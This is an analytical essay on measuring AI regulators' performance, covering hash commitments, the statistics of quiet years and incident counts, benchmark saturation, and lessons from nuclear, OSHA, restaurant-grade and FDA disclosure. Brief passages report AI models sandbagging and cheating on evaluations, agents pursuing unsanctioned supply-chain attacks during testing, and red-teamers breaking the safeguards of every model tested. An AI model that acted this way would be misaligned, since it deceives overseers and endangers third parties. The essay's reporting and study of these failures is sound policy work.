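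Before a test, the regulator would put its criteria, items and marking guide into a file, calculate the file's fingerprint and publish it. After the test, it could release the file or show it to cleared reviewers, who would calculate the fingerprint again. If the fingerprints matched, the regulator could not have lowered its pass mark or dropped awkward questions after publishing the first one. The regulator would also have to add a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, if the file contained only a pass mark from 1 to 100, a developer could calculate all 100 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

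The regulator could also publish a separate fingerprint for each item, which would let it reveal some items without the rest. Suppose 20 of its 200 items are badly written. If a public lottery picks 20 items for release after the test, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of them is bad. The regulator could not prepare a few good examples to show the public, because it would not know in advance which items would be chosen. It would lose those 20 items for future tests, and this method would not suit items that are too dangerous to publish.

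A dishonest regulator could still publish fingerprints for ten tests and later reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, regulators should list every fingerprint in a numbered public register and eventually account for each one. Even then, a matching fingerprint would not prove that the regulator ran the test in the file, or that the test was any good. Reviewers would still have to compare the file with the raw results.

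Developers could make commitments too, by publishing a fingerprint of each model they submit. An inspector could later check whether the model on sale was the same one. Members of the public could check this themselves if anyone can download the model, but they would have to rely on the inspector if it runs only on the company's computers.

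## Why AI safety outcomes are hard to measure

Anyone can judge a central bank against the published inflation rate, but an AI regulator has no equivalent number. Its most important achievement would be preventing harm that would otherwise have happened. People have to infer how well it is doing from years without major incidents, incident reports and test results, all of which can mislead them.

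### Why quiet years prove little

The worst harms from AI, such as an engineered epidemic, should be rare even under a mediocre regulator. Suppose such disasters strike independently, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a quiet record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

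e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Ten years without a disaster rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, or three disasters a decade. Showing that the rate is below one a decade takes about 30 years without a disaster.

| Quiet years | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 0.2 | Chance if the true rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 13.5% | 36.8% |
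| 20 | 0.15 | 1.8% | 13.5% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 5.0% |

An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that a reform halved the rate of disasters from 0.2 to 0.1 a year or left it unchanged. After ten years without a disaster, she should put the chance that it worked at only 73%. She would need about 23 such years to reach odds of ten to one. Exactly one disaster in the first ten years would still be slight evidence that the reform worked, because that outcome has a 37% chance at the lower rate and a 27% chance at the higher one, but voters would probably take it as evidence that the reform failed.

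The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

A regulator can collect evidence faster by testing a model than by waiting for disasters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. This is useful evidence about common faults, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of this result. But a model that failed once in 10,000 prompts would get the same result 95% of the time, and if it received a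 million such prompts a day, it would give about 100 harmful answers a day.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one idea. If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, then by Kaur's formula they provide only about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team breaks a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so a single failed attack is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. But this inference depends on knowing those percentages, so the team has to try the same attack on a model already known to be dangerous. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report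 how often the attack succeeds on them.

### Why incident counts can go up as harm goes down

Smaller harms are more frequent, so a government could count those instead. But the count depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose a country has 100 serious AI incidents in a year and people report 20% of them. The government then passes a law protecting people who report. The next year, incidents fall to 80 and the share reported rises to 50%. The official count doubles from 20 to 40, although the country has become safer.

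It would be more dangerous if the count fell while incidents rose. If incidents rose from 80 to 100 but companies became more secretive and reported 20% of them instead of 50%, the count would fall from 40 to 20. A regulator whose budget depended on lowering the count would have a reason to discourage reports.

Counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, and passed that total before the end of 2025. The counts may have risen because AI became more dangerous, because more people used it, or because journalists and volunteers became more interested in recording its failures.

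Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing two lists. Suppose a regulator knows of 40 incidents and insurers know of 30, with 15 on both lists. The regulator has found half of the insurers' incidents. If it has also found half of all the others, the true total is about 80. This estimate will be too low if prominent incidents tend to appear on both lists and less noticeable ones on neither.

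The British government plans to require more reporting. In October, its AI minister announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If Parliament passes them, recorded incidents will probably rise in the first few years even if AI becomes no more dangerous.

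### Systems and uses that keep changing

The calculation for quiet years assumes that the underlying rate stays constant. But developers replace their models within months, so 30 quiet years would be poor evidence about the models people used in the thirtieth year.

A model can also behave differently depending on how people use it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output varied with the mode of use and whether the model could search the web. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power changes its measured capability. A model could therefore stay below a regulator's capability threshold in a test but exceed it when a customer pays for more computing power.

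Growing use of AI makes incident counts harder to compare from year to year. If incidents triple while use grows tenfold, incidents per use fall by 70%. But it isn't obvious how to measure use, because a thousand AI agents working unattended for a week may create more risk than a billion short conversations about recipes.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging earlier, while models are still being developed. A count of harms from released products would have missed July's attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment.

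### What would have happened without the regulator

When a regulator blocks a model, nobody can observe what the model would have done. If the following year passes without a serious incident, the regulator's supporters can credit the block, and the developer can reply that the model was harmless.

Suppose 20 developers each apply for approval to release a model, and each model has a 5% chance of causing a major disaster within a year of release. A strict regulator that blocks all 20 will see no disasters from them. If the risks are independent, there is still a 36% chance that a reckless regulator that approves all 20 will have the same record. An observer who saw only the outcomes could then easily prefer the reckless regulator, because the public would also have had the benefits of 20 new models.

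Regulators can sometimes make a rough comparison when another developer releases a model similar to one they blocked. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If this pattern holds, a blocked model may soon have a freely available equivalent, and the regulator can see how people use it. But defenders will have had those months to fix weaknesses in their software. If the later model does no damage, the block may have been unnecessary, or it may have given defenders the time they needed to make the later release safe.

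It is also hard to know who deserves credit when a year passes without an attack. Suppose a regulator discovers that a chatbot will explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer fixes the fault, and no attack follows. The regulator's test may have prevented one, but the developer might have found the fault itself, or nobody with the necessary laboratory skills may have wanted to try. It is similarly unclear how much AISI contributed to the large increase in the effort it needed to get past one developer's biological safeguards, since the developer had its own commercial and legal reasons to improve them.

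A regulator can record what a developer planned before a review and what it changed afterwards. These records could show that the developer added a safeguard because of the regulator, but not that the safeguard prevented any harm.

It is easier to find out why an incident happened than to show that a safety measure prevented one, because an incident leaves evidence. In October, AISI published an examination of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain during the institute's own testing. Investigators can read the record of what an AI agent did and look for the moment when someone could have stopped it, but there is no comparable record of an attack that never took place.

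### What test scores leave out

Test scores are the easiest safety proxy to obtain, and they let a regulator compare models before anyone gets hurt. But a good score is evidence of safety only if it predicts less real-world harm.

Medicine has a famous example of a proxy that failed. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of them were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial, patients given either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those given a placebo.

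Nobody has shown that AI safety scores reliably predict harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this link as an unsolved problem, partly because real tasks have vague goals and tests rarely include representative groups of users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

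Scores also become less informative when all the leading models do about equally well, which researchers call *saturation*. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

Saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

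The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. However, the figure of 29 depends heavily on how they measured uncertainty. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 92%, their index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Using all 400 questions would give 0.05, which counts as low. When they recalculated the index using the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

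Most of these benchmarks measure capability, but safety tests can saturate too. *Pressure Reveals Character* tested 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios and found scores near the maximum for some behaviours, including the handling of harmful content. It acknowledges that the models may handle these situations well or that the scenarios may be too easy. A regulator would have to determine which explanation is right before presenting a near-perfect score as a success. Keeping the questions secret may not prevent saturation, since Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though they had only four private ones.

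Many researchers do not report enough to show whether a difference between two scores is real. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials.

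Safety scores can also improve without models becoming less dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable, so gains in capability can be mistaken for gains in safety. A more capable model might interpret a safety test more accurately and also give a skilled attacker better help.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can understate or overstate what a model can do, and the regulator cannot assume that these errors cancel out. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging* and have observed in experiments. It may also cheat and appear more capable than it is. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

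### Near misses, broken safeguards and second opinions

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a regulator can detect changes in their rate sooner. If reported near misses fell from 50 one year to 25 the next, chance alone would produce a change that large less than 1% of the time, assuming the events are independent. The regulator could detect this fall in two years, while detecting a similar fall in disasters could take decades. But the fall would be good news only if people were still reporting the same share of near misses, and if near misses and disasters had the same causes.

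Near misses can also suggest better tests. AI agents took unsanctioned actions during AISI's own evaluations, and AISI later published results from simulations of similar behaviour. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The regulator can measure the rate of such attempts each time a developer submits a new model, although this rate is not an estimate of how often the attacks will happen outside a simulation.

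Counting *safeguard failures* avoids the problem of unreported incidents, because the testers cause the failures themselves. But a pass or fail result is of little use. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that people got past the safeguards of all 22 anonymised models, in a total of 1.8 million attempts. Measuring how much time or expertise a break takes distinguishes models better, but the result depends on the attackers' skill as well as the model's safeguards. In February, AISI described an automated attack that could break even the best-defended systems. Such a tool might need much less time to defeat a safeguard that took experts days.

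Agreement between evaluators helps check whether a result depends on who ran the test. Government institutes have used different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. In July, their international network issued a best-practice guide that covers areas including model settings and scoring criteria. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreeing on these should make evaluations more comparable. Shared methods would make disagreements easier to interpret, but agreement would be weaker evidence that a result is correct, because the institutes would also share any flaws in the methods.

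The most valuable check would be whether evaluations predicted later incidents. A regulator could rate every model before release and compare the ratings with what happened. Suppose it rates 20 models as higher risk and 20 as lower risk, and within a year eight of the higher-risk models and two of the lower-risk models are involved in serious incidents. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15, so the ratings probably have some predictive value, but the regulator would want another year of data.

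More capable models tend to receive higher risk ratings and may also have more users, so they could have more incidents even if the regulator's tests measured nothing relevant to safety. Accurate ratings can also look wrong if the regulator orders strong safeguards for higher-risk models and these work, because those models may then have the same number of incidents as lower-risk ones. The regulator should therefore record each model's safeguards and amount of use alongside its rating, and compare models that had similar safeguards.

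None of these proxies is an adequate measure of safety on its own. Predictive accuracy is the closest to what the public cares about, but it will take the longest to establish. For now, the effort needed to break a safeguard and carefully investigated near misses are probably more informative than benchmark scores or raw incident counts.

### What nuclear power can measure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes performance indicators for every commercial reactor each quarter. One is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns (*scrams*) per 7,000 hours of operation, a little less than a year. A plant with more than three drops out of the best of four colour-coded bands and is likely to be inspected more.

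This indicator works better than anything available for AI because everyone agrees on what a scram is, operators have to report each one, and inspectors stationed at the plant can check the reports. Dividing by operating hours also allows a fair comparison between a reactor that ran all year and one that closed for repairs. AI has no comparable agreed event to count or unit of use to divide by.

Reactors also change slowly. The United States has more than 90, so it gains more than 90 reactor-years of experience annually, and much of what engineers learn from one plant applies to others. They know how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and can calculate how much each failure raises the chance of damage to the reactor core. A scram, or emergency shutdown, is therefore a proxy with a known connection to core damage. AI evaluators have no comparable model of how much more likely an epidemic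 becomes when an AI system scores higher on a virology test.

The indicators still miss some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had been doing well on the commission's indicators, which did not cover hidden corrosion.

Aviation has a better system for collecting near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. An AI reporting system could copy this division of roles. But NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. Even in this mature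 system, the share of near misses that people report is unknown.

### Acting before the data arrive

Some people conclude that governments should wait for better evidence before they restrict AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. A group of 17 researchers argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before making major commitments to address it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no past data to calibrate them.

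Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. They see a poor understanding of the risks as a reason for regulation that produces information.

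The argument for regulating AI before there is firm evidence of harm is strong for duties to report incidents, keep records and allow outside tests. These duties impose a relatively small burden if AI turns out to be safer than people feared, and they produce the data that sceptics want. The argument is much weaker for blocking a model on the basis of a proxy measure that may be wrong. The history of tobacco is a reason to be suspicious of companies that ask for delay, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence is acting in bad faith.

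A regulator that has to decide anyway can at least state how much worse it considers releasing an unsafe model than delaying a safe one. In Kaur's version of this calculation, the regulator treats the first mistake as 100 times as bad, so it should clear a model only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, 915 prompts with no harmful responses would be enough to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% would take 92,097. For still rarer harms, no practical number of prompts would be enough, so a regulator that accepted only this kind of proof would never clear a model that might cause a rare catastrophe.

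If the regulator treated the unsafe release as only ten times as bad, it would need about half as many prompts. Outcome data cannot show whether 10 or 100 is right, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to accept in return for the benefits. Under Tucker's principles, elected politicians should make this kind of choice, and they can do so only if the regulator publishes the number it uses.

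## How to find out whether disclosure improves accountability

Researchers could ask whether disclosure helps outsiders find and correct a regulator's mistakes, or whether it reduces harm. Measuring its effect on harm could take decades, because AI disasters should be rare. Researchers can study its effect on mistakes now, because a regulator that makes many decisions will get some wrong.

Disclosure might make a regulator more accountable without making AI safer, if the errors outsiders catch never put anyone in danger. Fear of publicity might also make companies more careful while the regulator's own mistakes go unnoticed. Most of the evidence from other fields concerns the effects on companies and professionals, and it comes from authorities that published their findings but not their methods.

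### Naming employers that break safety rules

In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, began issuing press releases about employers that broke the rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), OSHA sent a release to local media and trade publications whenever violations led to a fine of at least $40,000.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Employers fined $41,000 had probably behaved much like those fined $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the larger fines. If other workplaces improved more after the larger fines, publicity was the likely reason. Johnson found that other workplaces complied much better after a press release and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.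 Duke University, where Johnson worked, put the improvement at up to 73%.

This is good evidence that disclosure can reduce harm. But OSHA disclosed employers' names and violations, not how its inspectors reached their findings, so the study cannot show whether outsiders became better at catching OSHA's mistakes. The effect also seems to have depended on workers, since Johnson's evidence suggests employers complied to avoid costly reactions from them. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. Most people a dangerous AI model could hurt don't work for its developer, so they have less power than employees to make the developer change.

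### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene and having them display the grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

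Ho and his co-authors dispute that result, though they did not re-examine the other two. In the mid-1990s, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently mainly from a single egg ranch. The outbreak was already fading when Los Angeles introduced grades. In 1998, the rate of salmonella illness fell by 20% in Los Angeles, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When the researchers ran the original model as if the rest of southern California had introduced grades, it showed nearly the same benefit there.

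They also found a flaw in the model, which used other digestive illnesses as a comparison and assumed that, outside Los Angeles, these followed the same trend as food-related ones. The table shows how average hospital admissions actually changed after grading began, on a logarithmic scale where −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

| Type of illness | Los Angeles | Rest of southern California |
|---|---|---|
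| Food-related | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 |

Los Angeles did no better than its neighbours. But when Ho and colleagues applied the original model to this comparison, it averaged the neighbours' trends in food-related and other digestive illness into a single fall of 0.05. Compared with that average, Los Angeles appeared to have an unusually large fall in food-related illness and an unusual rise in other digestive illness. The model attributed the combined gap, about −0.28, to restaurant grades.

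In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of southern California, but find that it was pronounced compared with central and northern California. Southern California seems the fairer comparison because it had the same outbreak. That comparison would be misleading if grades in Los Angeles had also led restaurants in nearby counties to improve, but Ho and colleagues tested for this and found no significant evidence of it.

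Grades may still have prevented illness. A few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food poisoning, so admissions vary a lot from year to year. Ho and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their paper that sounder study designs could miss even a substantial benefit.

The dispute also shows that outsiders need the data and a reason to spend months checking it, as well as a published method, to find mistakes. Jin and Leslie had published their equation, so anyone could have noticed the missing term, but nobody re-examined the illness result for nearly 15 years. Ho and his co-authors did so only after they tried to plan a trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area and found that hospital admissions varied too much to measure the expected benefit. They also needed hospital records that are difficult to obtain.

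Ho's *Fudging the nudge* (2012) is closer to the kind of check an AI regulator would face. Ho used New York City's inspection records to study its grading system, and concluded that inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable. But the city did not disclose what type of inspection each record described, so he had to develop an algorithm to work it out. He called for "transparency about transparency", meaning that regulators should release detailed records so that outsiders can check how well a disclosure programme works.

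### Surgical report cards

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on the results of heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied the effects of these report cards using national records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The study included everyone at risk of needing heart surgery, not just those who had it.

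Hospitals responded to the report cards by giving severely ill patients fewer bypass operations and more often using less effective treatments that the cards did not cover, according to the University of Bristol's summary. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals. On balance, however, Dranove and colleagues found that in the short run care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

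Someone who looked only at surgical results could have missed this harm, because some of the people harmed never had the operation. An AI regulator could create a similar problem by publishing the share of its decisions that later proved wrong, because it could lower that share by avoiding the models that were hardest to judge. A study of disclosure should therefore also count the models the regulator chose not to review.

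### Comparing public statements with the full record

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. The agency traditionally published these letters only if it later approved the drug, so the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015). Lurie said the companies' statements were typically accurate but incomplete. Companies made matching statements for only 19 of the 32 letters that asked for a new clinical trial (Karst and Torrente, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, 2015). AJMC reported that seven letters noted high death rates among trial participants, but only one press release mentioned deaths.

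The FDA can also refuse to begin reviewing an application. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave.

FDA staff worked on both studies. A short press release can't repeat a whole letter, but that doesn't justify leaving out deaths. The studies show that company announcements are a bad substitute for a regulator's published reasons, though not whether those reasons were right.

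An inspector general could use the same method on an AI regulator by listing every reason and doubt in the regulator's confidential file and counting how many appeared in its public account. This would take weeks, not decades, and would show whether the regulator was hiding doubts about the models it cleared.

In July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a public database. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that all of them concerned drugs the FDA had since approved, and that most were already public. The bigger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It had never before made such letters public, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). About two dozen of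 them revealed applications the public hadn't known about, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*.

Companies now had more reason to describe the letters accurately. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warned them in April that investors and enforcement authorities could compare their statements with the FDA's reasons. But Fierce Biotech reported that the FDA stopped publishing new letters that month after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the practice. The FDA posted 14 more on 10 July. One lawyer had already told RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, that prompt release might break the FDA's own disclosure rules.

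Researchers could now repeat the comparison by Lurie and his colleagues to see whether company announcements became more complete after September 2025. They could also use the letters to check the FDA's decisions, for example by looking for cases where it rejected one company's drug for a flaw it tolerated in another's. The pause would complicate the comparison over time, because some companies may have written their announcements without expecting the FDA to publish the letter. The FDA also redacts each letter before release, which may hide some differences between cases.

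### Independence and accountability in competition agencies

In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) studied whether independence and accountability improve a regulator's work. They compared competition authorities, which investigate cartels and mergers, in 30 mostly rich countries from 2005 to 2014. They scored each authority's legal independence on 18 criteria, such as how easily politicians could dismiss its head, and its accountability to politicians on 11, such as whether it had to submit annual plans and reports.

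Koop and Hanretty measured quality using one-to-five-star ratings from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities and combines their answers with its own staff's judgement. They preferred these ratings to economic outcomes because many things besides the regulator affect how competitive a market is. They also rejected counts of cases, because an authority that prosecutes many cartels may be good at finding them or may have failed to deter companies from forming them. The number of models an AI regulator blocked would be just as hard to interpret.

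Authorities that were more independent received higher ratings. In a model that controlled for factors such as staff numbers, legal powers and general government effectiveness, the coefficient for independence was 0.69 (standard error 0.24). The coefficient for accountability was −0.76 (standard error 0.34), so authorities with more duties to report to politicians tended to have lower ratings. The accountability result is less reliable because it lost statistical significance in some alternative versions of the analysis. Koop and Hanretty also expected independence to help more where accountability was strong, but found no significant evidence of this.

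The ratings have weaknesses. Only about one in seven of the experts the publication identified answered its survey, and it does not release the data needed to check how much they agreed. The ratings reward vigorous enforcement and victories in court, which some citizens might not think are the best measures of quality. They correlate only moderately (0.38 and 0.41) with business executives' views of competition policy and market dominance.

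The negative result is not good evidence against publishing methods and reasons, because the accountability score mostly measures routine duties such as submitting budgets and annual reports. An authority could score highly while publishing nothing about how it decided a case. Koop and Hanretty suggest that such duties may create paperwork or let politicians influence decisions indirectly. Their study gives reason to doubt that requiring an AI regulator to send more reports to ministers would by itself improve its decisions.

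### A planted-error experiment

None of these studies tested whether publishing a regulator's methods helps outsiders catch its errors. A regulator, or preferably a body independent of it, could test this with the experiment proposed below. The results described are hypothetical.

1. The organisers take 40 evaluation reports and plant one known error in a copy of each. The errors might include a wrong margin of error, failed runs left out of the total, or a marking guide that counts vague answers as refusals.
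2. They randomly choose 20 of the reports and give reviewers the full methods along with the findings and reasons. For the other 20, reviewers get only the findings and reasons. A different reviewer reads each report.
3. The reviewers have the same amount of time to list any errors they find, and specialists who don't know which version each reviewer saw decide whether the list includes the planted error.

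Suppose reviewers find the error in 50% of the reports with full methods and 20% of the others. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20) ≈ 0.143

The gap of 30 percentage points is therefore about 2.1 times its standard error. This would be encouraging but not conclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time, according to an exact test suited to small samples.

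The organisers could get a clearer answer from the same 40 reports by giving both versions of each one to different reviewers. The same detection rates would then produce a gap about three times its standard error. Both groups would also contain the same errors, so the result could not be skewed by one group having easier ones.

If every planted error were visible only in the methods, reviewers with the methods would obviously do better. The organisers should therefore include some reasoning errors that reviewers could spot without the methods, model the rest on mistakes real evaluators have made, and report results separately for each type of error. They should also include some reports without a planted error, because reviewers with more material may raise more false alarms.

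Another version could compare how well reviewers do when given the full methods with and without the test items. If they did almost as well without the items, the regulator would have good reason to keep the items secret. If they did much worse, the regulator should at least show the items to cleared reviewers.

### Measuring what happens after someone finds an error

The experiment would measure only part of accountability, which also requires the regulator to answer criticism and face consequences. A regulator's forum could track other measures during its normal work.

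| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Replication rate | How often a second team repeats an evaluation and reaches the same decision | Both teams may use the same flawed method |
| Time to correction | Days between a well-founded complaint and a public correction | The regulator may fix small errors quickly and dispute serious ones |
| Decisions changed | How often outside criticism leads the regulator to change a decision | A careful regulator may have few decisions to change |
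| Forecast accuracy | How the regulator's stated probabilities compare with what happened | The regulator may choose easy questions |

To measure replication, the forum should also count the evaluations that the second team could not repeat because the published method lacked necessary details. Otherwise, a regulator could get a perfect replication rate by publishing the full method for only its simplest tests.

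The forecasts should concern events that people can observe soon, such as whether an outside team will get past a model's safeguards within 90 days. The forum could score them with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the regulator gives each of ten models an 80% chance of withstanding attack, and eight do, its score is 0.16. If it had given each model a 99% chance, its score would be about 0.20, and if it had given each 50%, 0.25. The forum could choose the questions so that the regulator can't pick easy ones.

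### What the experiment would miss

The planted-error experiment would not measure gaming, because developers could not train their models on the published material. It also would not show how publication affects the regulator's staff, who might prepare more carefully or speak less openly, as Federal Reserve officials did. It would be a poor guide to deliberate deception, since a dishonest official could falsify the methods too.

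An experiment that asks outside reviewers to find mistakes in evaluation reports would probably overstate how many errors outsiders catch in practice. The reviewers would have time set aside for the task and would know that some reports contained mistakes, whereas most published reports might never be read carefully. Paying outside teams to check a random sample of real evaluations would reduce this problem.

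The regulator could learn more from a trial with real publications. It might publish its full methods, minus the most dangerous details, immediately for a random half of its evaluations and after two years for the rest. Researchers could then compare how many real errors outsiders reported and how quickly the regulator corrected them. Random selection would be more useful than a cutoff like OSHA's, because the regulator would review too few models for many to fall just above or below the cutoff.

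Even this would probably not show an effect on serious harm, because disasters should be too rare for a reliable comparison between the two halves.
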